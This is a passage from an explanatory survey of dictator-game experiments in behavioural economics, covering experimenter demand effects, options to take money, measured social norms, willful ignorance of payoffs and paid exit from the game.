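Some people do seem to mind if the recipient learns that they gave nothing. When the recipient would learn of the dictator's choice only if the gift was zero, fewer dictators gave nothing and more gave exactly 5 cents, the smallest gift that kept the recipient from finding out. But few of those who would normally give kept everything when they could do so without the recipient knowing. The share giving nothing rose by 8 percentage points when recipients never learned of the game and by 5 points when they learned only of positive gifts, but neither increase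 was significant. The average gift fell by about 6 cents when recipients never learned of the game, which was close to significant (p = 0.07).

Winking's design tests the effect of the recipient's knowledge but not the experimenter's. As he notes, dictators in all four groups knew that a researcher would record their choice, so the private game was not completely private. A person whose choice nobody would know might give less than 13.5 cents.

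### Does secrecy suggest that people should be selfish?

Winking also considered the opposite problem. His instructions heavily emphasised unusual rules about what the recipient would learn, and dictators may have given less because they guessed that he expected them to. This would be an experimenter demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants or expects.

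The same objection applies more strongly to the cardboard boxes and blank slips. A dictator who has to open an envelope inside a box, and reads that nobody, including the experimenter, will know what they did, may well wonder why. They could plausibly conclude that the experimenter expects people to keep the money. The economist George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that this could explain the small gifts in the double-blind game.

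Hoffman and colleagues chose secrecy partly to avoid demand effects. In their quiz version, they told the winners they had "earned the right" to be sellers, which they realized participants could take as encouragement to keep more. They also thought the usual random assignment of roles might encourage generosity. People often use lotteries to share out scarce things fairly, such as hunting permits, so participants who receive their roles at random may feel the experimenter is being fair to them and that they should be fair to each other.

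If both procedures contain hints, the difference in gifts between them could come from the hints alone. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary dictator who has $10 and would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the game. If the recipient knows, the dictator guesses that the experimenter hopes for generosity and gives $5. If the recipient does not know, he guesses that the experimenter hopes for selfishness and gives nothing. The experimenter then finds that privacy lowers gifts by $5, when its true effect is zero. Bardsley, whose argument is discussed in the next section, treats dictator giving itself as largely an artefact of the experiment.

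### Telling participants what to do, in both directions

Experimenters can't see what participants think is expected of them, so they can't be sure they have removed demand effects. De Quidt and colleagues deliberately create these effects and measure how much behaviour changes. They tell some dictators that they expect them to give more than they normally would, and others that they expect them to give less.

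Let a be the average gift that dictators would make if they did not care what the experimenter wanted, and let b be the average gift in the ordinary experiment, which may contain hidden hints. Let "low" and "high" be the average gifts of dictators who hear that the experimenter expects less or more. The method rests on two assumptions:

low ≤ b ≤ high

low ≤ a ≤ high

If both conditions hold, the bias b − a is at most high − low in either direction. For example, if the two groups give 25% and 31% of the endowment, the natural gift lies between those figures, and hidden hints moved the ordinary result by at most 6 percentage points.

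The method also puts bounds on the difference between two procedures. Suppose that dictators in a double-blind version give 10% when told that the experimenter expects less and 16% when told that the experimenter expects more. Secrecy then lowers giving by at least 9 points, from 25% to 16%, and by at most 21 points, from 31% to 10%. Since even the smallest of these effects is a drop, hints about what the experimenter expects could not explain the whole difference.

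Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing the groups with dictators who receive no message. They can't check the second directly, because nobody observes the natural gift. It holds if the explicit message influences participants' guesses at least as much as the hidden hints do. In the model of de Quidt and colleagues, a participant's guess runs from −1 (the experimenter certainly wants less) to 1 (the experimenter certainly wants more). If a hidden hint points to less and the message points to more, the guess is

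(message − hint) / (1 − message × hint)

where each signal has a strength between 0 and 1. With a hint of 0.5 and a message of 0.7, the guess is about 0.3, so the participant gives more than they naturally would, as the method requires. With a message of only 0.3, the guess is about −0.24. The participant still gives too little, and the supposed upper limit lies below the natural gift. If the double-blind procedure is a very strong hint, then a mild message is not enough to limit its effect.

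De Quidt and colleagues used two kinds of message. The weak one told participants what the researchers expected people who saw the instructions to do. The strong one told them they would do the researchers a favour by giving more, or by giving less. The researchers tested the method on eleven common tasks, including the dictator game, in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people.

With the weak messages, the gap between the two directions averaged 0.13 standard deviations over all tasks and was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the dictator game. If gifts have a standard deviation of about 23 points, as in the data on gender differences, the dictator game gap is 5 to 7 points. The strong messages produced an average gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The dictator game had one of the largest gaps, at least 14 points by the same conversion.

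These gaps compare people told to give more with people told to give less, whereas secrecy might hint only at giving less. Compared with no message, the weak message to give more raised gifts, but the weak message to give less did not lower them. So if hints explain why gifts in the double-blind game were so small, they must have been much stronger than a plain statement that the researchers expected less giving. They may have been, since the dictators in room A handled cash under elaborate precautions, while the online participants moved a slider on a screen.

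The method would also fail if many people did the opposite of what they thought the researchers wanted. To check, de Quidt and colleagues had people play the dictator game or an investment game twice, the second time with a strong message. About 65% changed their choice in the direction of the message, 30% did not change it and only 5% went the other way.

### Later tests

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered studies with 2,254 people in total, one of which was a dictator game meant to replicate earlier work on demand effects. They told some participants the study's hypothesis and others nothing. Those who heard the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, but they did not behave differently in any of the studies. This suggests that even the 5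 to 7 point effect of the weak messages may be an overestimate for some groups of online participants.

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested how much a dishonest researcher could distort results with the strong messages. They ran four well-known comparisons between two versions of a decision, in a laboratory and on two online platforms, and used the messages to push participants in opposite directions in the two versions. Participants responded very little in all three settings, and the messages never removed or reversed a real difference. But where no real difference existed, the messages could produce a false one in a large enough online sample.

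That last result matters most for small effects. The 6-cent gap in Winking's private game is about the size of the shift that de Quidt and colleagues produced with weak messages, so participants' guesses about what he expected could account for it. The gap between the double-blind game and Forsythe and colleagues' game is much larger. Any part of it that secrecy doesn't explain is more likely to come from differences in the instructions and the participants than from such guesses.

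## Letting the dictator take money as well as give it

In the dictator games described so far, dictators could give money or keep it, but they could not take any from the recipient. Keeping everything was therefore the most selfish choice on offer. Nicholas Bardsley and John List independently tested whether this restriction produces some of the gifts, by letting dictators take money too. Bardsley presented his experiments in 2005 and published them in 2008 as *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?*

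### List's four versions

List recruited students at the University of Maryland and put dictators and recipients in separate rooms. Everybody had $5, and dictators had another $5 to allocate. In the baseline version, a dictator could pass the recipient between $0 and $5 in steps of 50 cents. A second version also let dictators take $1 from the recipient, and a third let them take up to $5. The last version also let dictators take up to $5, but all the players first worked for their money by handling mail for a charity fundraiser for 30 minutes. Dictators earned $10 for this and recipients $5. Each student played only one version. In the table, a negative transfer means the dictator took money.

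| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Can take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
| Can take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Can take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

The baseline gifts, about 27% of the extra $5, are typical of the dictator game. Adding a single option to take money halved the share of dictators who gave anything, and when they could take as much as they could give, almost nobody gave. The median dictator in the $5 version took $4.50, so at least half took less than they could.

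Only three of the 47 dictators who had worked for the money gave anything, but few took much either. Thirty-one (66%) neither gave nor took, and 13 took something. Recipients finished with $4.00 on average, compared with $2.52 when dictators had the same options but nobody had earned the money. The share of dictators who give is therefore a poor guide to how much recipients end up with.

List explains the taking by proposing that dictators weigh the money against a moral cost of behaving selfishly. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 in the $5 version as took $1 in the $1 version. If the moral cost of taking is the same for any amount, some people must feel that it outweighs $1 but not $5.

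These groups are small, especially the baseline group of 24. The drop from 71% to 35% is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 59 percentage points. The experiment shows clearly that the option to take reduces giving, but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

### Why fixed preferences do not explain the drop

Suppose a dictator in the baseline version gives $2, which leaves $8 for the dictator and $7 for the recipient. This dictator prefers that division to $10 and $5, the result of giving nothing. The $1 version adds one more possible division, $11 and $4. The other options are unchanged, so a dictator who cares only about the final amounts should still give $2 unless they prefer the new division.

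Some of List's dictators did take money, so part of the drop could come from people who would give if they could not take, but who prefer taking when they can. To behave this way, the dictator in the example would have to like 11 and 4 best, 8 and 7 next, and 10 and 5 least. But 10 and 5 lies two-thirds of the way from 8 and 7 to 11 and 4, and economists normally assume that people do not rank a compromise below both extremes.

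Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion formula rules out this ranking. It predicts that dictators in the baseline either give $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50, or give nothing. Those who give $2.50 have no reason to take a dollar and widen the gap, so the formula predicts the same gifts in the first two versions. In List's data, equal splits fell more than any other choice when dictators could take $1.

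### Giving because the experiment seems to be about giving

Bardsley's design was close to List's. In the most similar version, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and the option to take again reduced giving. He concluded that gifts in the dictator game are probably an artefact of the experiment. On this reading, participants infer what a study is about from what it allows them to do. If they can only keep money or give it away, the study seems to be about giving, so they give. Adding the option to take money removes the impression that the experimenter expects a gift.

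This is a kind of experimenter demand effect that comes from the options rather than from any message. In List's similar account, someone in authority has just handed the dictator money and now asks whether he or she would like to share it, so giving nothing looks entirely selfish.

The average transfer in List's experiment fell from 27% of the $5 to −50%, which is a large effect for a hint. Explicit requests to give more or less had a much smaller effect in the experiments of de Quidt and colleagues, although List's dictators also had a wider range of transfers to choose from.

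Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, repeated the baseline and $5 versions online with Danish adults. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, recruited them and held the key to their login codes, so the researchers could not link choices to names. When dictators could take up to 100 kroner from the recipient, 34% still gave something, and the average dictator took only 21 kroner. This went against List's suspicion that nearly everyone would take the full $5 if they were fully anonymous and the wording was right.

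The Danish instructions asked dictators in both versions to decide "what portion, if any" of their extra money to transfer, and those who could take then read that they could also transfer a negative amount. Fewer than half as many people gave when they could take, so the request alone is not enough to produce the usual gifts. The artefact reading can still explain the drop, because the extra sentence may have changed what people thought the study was about.

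### Whose money is it?

Cappelen and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test another explanation. Money that an experimenter hands out has no obvious owner. A dictator who can only give may think both players have a claim to it, while one who can also take may think the whole sum is his or hers. If so, the option to take should matter much less once both players have a clear claim.

The study had 881 participants aged 21 to 84, of whom 430 made a decision as dictators. Each pair had 300 kroner (about $50). The dictator started with 200 and the recipient with 100. In two of the four versions, the players first counted orange cells in a grid. Each earned 150 kroner for 12 correct answers in five minutes, so both had done the same work for the same pay. The table shows the share of dictators who gave something.

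| | Could only give | Could also take |
|---|---|---|
| Money handed out | 73.9% | 33.9% |
| Money earned equally | 70.8% | 35.6% |

The option to take lowered the share by 40 points when the experimenters handed out the money and by 35 points when the players had earned it. This difference is far from significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out a smaller role for entitlement, since earning the money could have weakened the effect by up to 23 points or strengthened it by up to 13. The effect did not differ significantly by gender, age or education, so it isn't peculiar to students.

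Working for the money changed almost nothing when both players earned the same, perhaps because the dictators already thought both had equal claims. It had a much bigger effect in List's experiment, where dictators earned twice as much as recipients for the same task. Cappelen and colleagues point out that people disagree about who deserves what in that situation.

### Paying people to guess the norm

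List prefers a third explanation, that the options determine which social norm applies. Giving nothing breaks a norm of sharing when the dictator can only give, but it looks restrained when the dictator could also have taken money. But a researcher can invent a norm to fit any result afterwards, so Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured norms separately, using people who never played the game.

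Krupka and Weber define a norm as a shared judgement of how appropriate each possible action is. They had 199 people read a description of a dictator game and rate every choice open to the dictator, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". For one choice, drawn at random, raters earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if they had given the most common rating in their session. This gave them a reason to report the rating they expected from others, even if they disagreed with it. The scale had four steps and no neutral middle, because raters might have chosen the middle simply as an easy answer to coordinate on. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them.

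About half of the raters read about a standard game, in which the dictator has $10 and the recipient nothing. The others read about a "bully" game, in which both have $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same final divisions of the $10, whereas in List's versions the option to take made new divisions possible.

| Dictator and recipient end with | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
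|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking money was rated less appropriate than failing to give it, even when the result was the same. Krupka and Weber derived two predictions from these ratings. First, more dictators should split equally in the bully game than in the standard game, because moving from an equal split to 8 and 2 lowers the rating by 1.60 points in the bully game and 1.31 in the standard game. Second, among dictators who keep more than half, a larger share should leave nothing in the bully game, because stopping at 8 and 2 instead of keeping everything raises the rating by only 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 in the standard game.

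Krupka and Weber tested the predictions on 106 other students, who divided cash between two envelopes out of the experimenters' sight. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37% split the money equally in the bully game and 17% did in the standard game. Of those who left the recipient less than $5, 16 of 31 left nothing in the bully game and 16 of 40 left nothing in the standard game. The evidence for the first prediction is strong. The second holds in their regression (p = 0.03), which adjusts for class size and groups the students by session, but a plain comparison of 16 in 31 with 16 in 40 would not be significant.

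Krupka and Weber then estimated how dictators trade money against appropriateness, with the formula

utility of an action = β × money kept + γ × rating

Here β is the weight on money, not on being ahead as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and γ is the weight on appropriateness. Dictators are more likely to choose actions with a higher utility. The estimates were 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. Appropriateness is rated from −1 to 1, so an average dictator would give up 2γ/β, or about $5.66, to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

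The same method helps to explain List's result. Raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 in his baseline game but at −0.26 when the dictator could also take $1. They also judged gifts of up to $1.50 significantly more appropriate, while their ratings for giving $2.50 or more hardly changed. With the weights that Krupka and Weber estimated from List's data (1.456 for money and 1.941 for appropriateness), the 0.49-point rise for giving nothing is worth about 65 cents to the dictator in a $5 game, which makes giving nothing more attractive compared with an equal split.

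The formula also predicted the direction of List's result when it used weights from the other experiment, but it predicted too much fair behaviour. The weights may change with the stakes. In List's $5 game, dictators would give up only $2.67 to move from one end of the scale to the other.

### How good are the ratings?

The ratings do not seem to predict choices merely because raters guess what most dictators do. Almost all the raters thought an equal split very or somewhat appropriate, but most dictators did not choose one. The formula needs both the money term and the ratings to fit the data. Raters also do not seem to favour one side in their answers. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a follow-up also titled *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people give similar ratings.

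Another worry is that paid raters might agree on an answer for reasons unrelated to norms. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by trying to distract more than 3,000 participants with other obvious answers they could agree on. The method still worked well, especially where people had clear expectations about appropriate behaviour.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison of the standard and bully games with 751 Americans, who again rated taking as less appropriate than not giving. About half of those who used Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. Even so, only 3 of the 22 average ratings in the paid version differed significantly from the originals. Paying people for correct guesses did not change the ratings.

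Huffman and colleagues also asked some people how socially appropriate they themselves thought each choice was. In their answers, the gap between the two games for the five divisions that favour the dictator was 0.43 points, about twice the 0.22 in the paid guessing task. These opinions also predicted the original students' choices best, though only by a small margin. The researchers warn that asking for opinions directly may work less well where norms are controversial, because people may hide unpopular views.

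Even good ratings do not fully separate the norm explanation from Bardsley's, because a rater who reads that a dictator can take money may draw the same conclusions about the study as the dictator does. The ratings do show that strangers agree on how the options change what is appropriate, and that their judgements predict choices in games they have not played.

### The pooled evidence

Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, attributed this to his coding of the option. They confirmed his other results, but with their coding the option significantly lowered giving, as it had in List's and Bardsley's experiments. Grech and colleagues, using their own corrections to the data, estimated a non-significant drop in giving of 6.5 percentage points. They describe the variable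 as marking games in which the dictator may take rather than give. That description could also cover games like the bully game, where the effect goes the other way.

In her doctoral thesis, Zhang reports that the effect disappears when the reference point is no longer the original endowment. List's figures show how this can happen if the average transfer is measured from the worst outcome the dictator could impose on the recipient, as a share of the distance to the best one. In the baseline version, dictators could leave recipients with between $5 and $10, and recipients finished with an average of $6.33, or 27% of the way up. The share was 22% when dictators could take $1 and 25% when they could take $5, so by this measure dictators were about equally generous in all three versions. The share rose to 40% when the players had earned the money.

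Dictators who give up about a quarter of whatever they are allowed to have are not following a fixed preference over final amounts. The recipient's average earnings fell from $6.33 in the baseline to $2.52 in the $5 version. List's result shows only that the range of options affects how much dictators leave the recipient, not that they stop caring about the recipient when they can take money.

Games in which the recipient starts with all the money are a separate case, so *Taking games* (Flage, 2024), a meta-analysis of 39 studies and 7,262 decisions, leaves out designs like List's. Recipients ended up with an average of 35.5% of the money when dictators chose how much to take and 27.5% when dictators chose how much to give, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. In Krupka and Weber's experiment, the figures were 31% and 25%.

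Flage offers three explanations. Dictators may feel that taking from somebody is worse than not giving to them, they may treat a gift as a loss but money they do not take as a missed gain, or they may tend to leave the money with whoever has it at the start. As evidence that people dislike taking, he cites a 2018 experiment by Korenok, Millner and Razzolini in which most dictators preferred a giving game to a taking game with identical payoffs, and would give up a substantial part of their money to avoid taking. The difference between the two games was larger when the recipient was a charity and when the players had earned the money.

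Single studies often miss this difference. Of the papers that Flage reviewed, 14 found that dictators left significantly more in the taking game, 3 found that they left significantly less, and 16 found no significant difference. Bardsley's third experiment, in which 29 people made both kinds of decision, is one of the 16. Flage's tests showed no sign of publication bias. However, about 70% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies, and he excluded two of the three papers with the opposite result, along with two that agreed with the average.

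## Hidden payoffs and the option to leave the game

List and Bardsley changed what dictators could do to the recipient. Some researchers instead let dictators avoid learning what the recipient would get, and others let them avoid the game altogether.

### A free button that many people do not press

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and option B paid $5. The recipient's payoff from each option depended on which of two sets of payoffs applied.

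| | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, conflicting payoffs | Recipient gets, matching payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some dictators played an open version and saw the conflicting payoffs. Choosing B cost them $1 and gave the recipient $4 more. Others played a hidden version and saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the two sets of payoffs were equally likely, and they could click a button to find out for free which one applied.

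*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (Yamamoto and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that 26% of dictators took the $6 in the open version and 63% took it in the hidden version. In the hidden version, 44% never clicked the button.

Dictators who care about the final amounts should not behave like this. Suppose a dictator values each of the recipient's dollars at w of his or her own. In the open version, B is worth 5 + 5w and A is worth 6 + w, so the dictator chooses B if w is above 0.25. In the hidden version, the recipient gets $3 on average under either option, so a dictator who does not look should take A, which is worth 6 + 3w on average. A dictator with a w above 0.25 who looks will take B if the payoffs conflict and A if they match, which is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. That is more than 6 + 3w, so a dictator who would choose B in the open version should look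 in the hidden one.

Everyone who would choose B in the open version therefore gains by clicking. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion formula implies the same, with a threshold of β = 0.2 in both versions. Only the roughly 26% who would take the $6 anyway had no reason to click.

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many dictators in the open version shared mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Dictators were also less generous in versions of the experiment where the recipient could not be sure how the outcome had come about.

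### How often people stay ignorant

Psychologists and economists call this behaviour willful ignorance and have repeated the experiment many times. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants chose not to look at the hidden payoffs, and having that option lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Linh Vu gives the shares as 55% with open payoffs and 39% with hidden ones. The original experiment found a drop of 37 points, more than twice as large.

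The share of participants who do not look is closer to the original. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combines the figures from 14 published studies that used the same game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% across studies, with a median of 44%.

Some of this variation has obvious causes. People look less often when looking costs money, when the fair option is more expensive, when the selfish option is unlikely to hurt anyone, or when they are short of time. But the way the screen presents the choice also matters. In the original design, a dictator who did nothing stayed ignorant. Grossman replicated this in 2014 and found that 42% did not look. The share fell to 25% when people had to answer yes or no to seeing the recipient's payoff, and it was lower still when the computer showed the payoff unless they declined.

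In a later experiment by Grossman and co-authors, far fewer people stayed ignorant when the button and the choice between A and B were on separate screens. Yet Grossman's 2014 experiment had found almost the same rate of ignorance with one screen as with two. Grossman and Hua also mention pilot studies in which small changes to the prompt's wording had large effects. They do not know whether such changes work through effort, attention or something else.

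Yamamoto and Hashimoto tested whether people look at hidden payoffs more often when the recipient has just had bad luck. Two hundred Japanese adults each earned ¥500 in a memory task. Half were then told that their partner, who was fictitious, had lost ¥400 of the same earnings in a lottery. All 200 then played as dictators and could keep ¥400 of a further ¥500, split it equally or keep only ¥100. Of the 100 dictators with hidden payoffs, 61 did not look, including 30 whose partner had not lost money and 31 whose partner had. Forty-five of the 100 kept ¥400, compared with 30 of the 100 who saw the payoffs from the start. The loss did not make participants report more sympathy, so this was a weak test of empathy.

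Oddly, in the same data, 28 of the 61 people who did not look chose an option that paid them less, without checking whether the partner would gain. People who stay ignorant as an excuse to keep the money would not do that.

### Excuses and inattention

Some people may ignore the button because they aren't paying attention. They see $6 and $5 and have no reason to choose the $5, so they make the same selfish choices as people looking for an excuse.

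Vu argues that carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more altruistic than people who saw the payoffs automatically. If people failed to look only because they were distracted, the two groups would be equally altruistic. Since 60% of people looked, Vu's figures imply that about 45% of those who did not look would have shared if they had seen the payoffs, compared with about 62% of those who did look.

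This argument rules out distraction as the only reason people skip the button, but it does not measure how many of them want an excuse. Selfish people have no use for the information, so they may skip the button without any wish to deceive themselves. That alone would make the people who press it more altruistic than average.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured the role of excuses with a new control group, in which the person choosing between A and B decided for two other participants and earned nothing from either option. These people had no selfish choice to excuse, so any who didn't look at the hidden payoffs must have had another reason.

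Across four studies, 62% to 72% of people did not look at the hidden payoffs when their own money was at stake, compared with 41% to 55% in the control group. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference to image concerns, which by this measure account for 19% to 34% of the decisions not to look. Researchers had usually estimated the role of image concerns by subtracting the share of people who are selfish in the open version from the share who do not look in the hidden one. In three of the studies, that method would have put the figure at 51% to 56%.

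One Mechanical Turk study also included two simpler versions of the decision, in which the first player earned the same amount whatever happened. Looking could therefore only help the second player and could not lead to a difficult choice. The table shows the share who did not look.

| | Chooser is the first player | Chooser is not a player |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, scaled down to cents | 65% | 52% |
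| First player earns the same either way | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a yes-or-no question about looking | 25% | 20% |

In the second row, nobody had a selfish reason to stay ignorant, but almost half did. Indifference to the second player doesn't explain this, because 92% chose the option that was better for that player when Exley and Kessler showed people these payoffs openly. The yes-or-no question roughly halved the share who stayed ignorant, which suggests that much of the ignorance came from confusion, laziness or inattention.

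The control group may still understate the role of excuses. If people concentrate harder when their own earnings depend on the choice, the control group is inattentive more often than ordinary dictators are. Exley and Kessler compared the columns in the lower two rows to check whether the control group was less engaged, and found no real difference. But the chooser's own earnings were fixed in all four of those cells, so the check could not detect an effect of having money at stake.

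tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed the same people across several decisions instead. Their 878 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, made each decision once with open payoffs and once with some payoffs hidden, over about ten days. One decision divided money between the participant and a charity. In another, participants chose between a fair and an efficient division for two charities. In the last, one option was simply better for one charity and no worse for the other. The shares who did not look were 23%, 20% and 13%.

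The researchers then sorted the people who had not looked when their own money was at stake:

| Where they did not look | Share | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only when their own money was at stake | 41% | Excuse, or no use for the information |
| There and in the choice between fair and efficient | 19% | Dislike of difficult choices |
| In all three decisions | 33% | Inattention |

Only about half of the people in the first row shared when the payoffs were visible and took the money when they were hidden, so only 21% of the cases of ignorance clearly fit the search for an excuse. Most of the others were selfish both times, and may have skipped the information because it would not have changed their choice.

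These shares are approximate. Each person had only one chance to look in each type of decision, so a careless person who happened to look twice out of three times could be counted in the excuse group. In addition, about a fifth of the original participants dropped out, and they were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed.

Grossman and Hua report contrary evidence from laboratory experiments by Grossman and van der Weele, in which people readily overcame the default and looked at the hidden payoffs when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. Other researchers found high rates of ignorance even when participants had to choose it actively. Excuse-seeking is therefore real but probably explains a minority of the ignorance among online participants.

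Inattention is a stronger argument against the claim that dictators deceive themselves than for the claim that they have a stable preference for fair outcomes. People who would give up a dollar for a stranger when they can see the consequences often do not make one free click to find out whether the dollar would help. How generous they appear therefore depends on whether the experimenter shows them the recipient's payoff.

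### Paying to leave

Dictators can also avoid an uncomfortable choice by leaving. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University divide $10 with another student in the room. The recipients were there for a different task and did not yet know about the game. After each dictator had written down a division, the experimenters offered the dictator $9 to leave. If the dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn of the game.

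A dictator who cares only about the two players' money should not accept the offer to leave, because a selfish one can keep $10 by staying and one who cares about the recipient can keep $9 and give $1. But 11 of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. The table combines the two studies.

| What the dictator had planned | Stayed | Left with $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Give something | 26 | 17 |
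| Keep everything | 15 | 3 |

Before the offer, 70% of the 61 dictators planned to give, and the average planned gift was 25% of the money. Afterwards, 43% gave something and recipients received 15% on average, as Koch and Normann calculate in the published version of their study, described below.

Dictators might leave because they dislike having to choose, because leaving makes them feel less responsible for the result, or because they think the experimenter wants somebody to accept the offer. To test these explanations, Dana, Cain and Dawes ran a private game with 24 other dictators, in which the recipient would never learn of the game and any gift would come with a note describing it as an additional payment. All three explanations apply equally to the private game, but only one of the 24 dictators left. Dictators therefore seem to leave mainly to keep the recipient from learning of the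 game.

The researchers suggested a formula in which dictators dislike disappointing the recipient. If the dictator gives g out of $10 and thinks that the recipient expects e, then

utility = 10 − g − a × |e − g|

where a is how much the dictator minds falling short. Suppose that e is $5. Keeping everything gives a utility of 10 − 5a, and giving half gives a utility of 5, so the dictator gives half if a is above 1. Leaving with $9 means that the recipient expects nothing, so the utility is 9. That beats keeping everything if a is above 0.2, and it always beats giving half.

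The formula explains why three dictators who had planned to give nothing paid a dollar to leave. But it also predicts that everyone who planned to give would leave, and 26 of the 43 who planned to give stayed. Some of those who stayed probably cared how much money the recipient got, as the researchers accept.

Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007), in *Is generosity involuntary?*, estimated the lowest payment for which people would leave the game. The mean was 82% of the endowment. Anyone who cares only about the players' money should ask for at least 100%, since they could stay and keep the whole endowment. Only 36% of participants asked for an amount consistent with selfish or social preferences.

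Dana, Cain and Dawes describe similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In a 1973 field experiment by the psychologist Samuel Gaertner, a man whose accent suggested that he was African American phoned white Americans, said that he had dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

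### Who stays when people can choose

An ordinary dictator game makes everyone decide whether to share, including people who would have avoided the situation. In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let people opt out. In the 2006 working paper, 74% of participants shared when they had to play, and fewer than a third did when they could opt out. Lazear and colleagues distinguish people who share willingly, people who share but would rather avoid the opportunity, and people who do not share.

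When nobody can leave the game, the average gift combines willing and reluctant sharers with people who give nothing. Suppose that, of 100 people with $10 each, 30 share willingly and give $4, 44 share reluctantly and give $3, and 26 give nothing. The amounts are invented, but they produce an average of $2.52, close to the usual result.

- If everyone has to play, recipients get 25% of the money.
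- If people can leave with their $10 and only the willing sharers stay, recipients get $120 in all, or 12% of what the 100 people had.
- Among those who stay, the average gift is $4, or 40%.

The same people would look more or less generous depending on who takes part and whom the researcher counts. People can often avoid a charity's request by crossing the road or ignoring a letter, so a gift of 28% in the laboratory may overstate what they give when they have that option.

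In a second experiment, Lazear and colleagues paid people to enter the sharing environment, but this did not simply reverse the effect, because the payment attracted the people who shared least. In the example, an extra $1 for playing would bring back the 26 who give nothing, since they would keep the whole dollar. Reluctant sharers would still stay away, because entering would earn them $1 and cost them $3. The average gift among those who played would fall from $4 to about $2.14, although nobody had become less generous.

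### Recipients who cannot know the source

If dictators give mainly because the recipient knows about the game, they should give much less when the recipient does not. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) found that they gave barely less. The experiment used Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind procedure, with £1 coins and metal discs in place of bills and slips of paper. The recipients were strangers chosen at random from British phone directories, who received the money by post. Some envelopes contained only the money, while others also contained the instructions for the experiment, so the recipient could see what the dictator had done.

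| | Dictators | Gave nothing | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient gets the instructions | 36 | 58% | £1.03 out of £10 |
| Recipient gets only the money | 36 | 64% | £0.94 out of £10 |

Koch and Normann concluded that people who still give under complete anonymity do so for internal reasons. The groups are too small to rule out an effect of the recipient's knowledge. The share who gave anything fell by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 28 points to a rise of about 17.

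Their result is compatible with the exit experiments. The double-blind procedure had already lowered the average gift to about 10%, so people who give only to look good had probably stopped giving in both groups. Dana, Cain and Dawes used an ordinary procedure, so there was more of this giving for the exit option to remove. In their private game the average gift was 18%, close to the 15% that recipients received when dictators could leave the standard game.

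Dictators may give for internal reasons other than concern for the recipient. Koch and Normann mention the pleasure of giving, guilt, and the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. Their dictators knew exactly how much the stranger would get, whereas dictators in the hidden version of Dana, Weber and Kuang's game could avoid finding out.

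## Wanting to look fair: the equal split as a signal

The exit experiments suggest that many dictators give partly because they don't want the recipient to think them selfish. This alone does not explain why so many give exactly half. A dictator who wanted to look as generous as possible could give 60%, and one who wanted to save a little money could give 45% and look almost as good. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, explain the equal split with two assumptions: people care about fairness to different degrees, and they like others to think that they care. They tested this theory's predictions in an experiment where the recipient could mistake a dictator's selfish choice for the result of chance.

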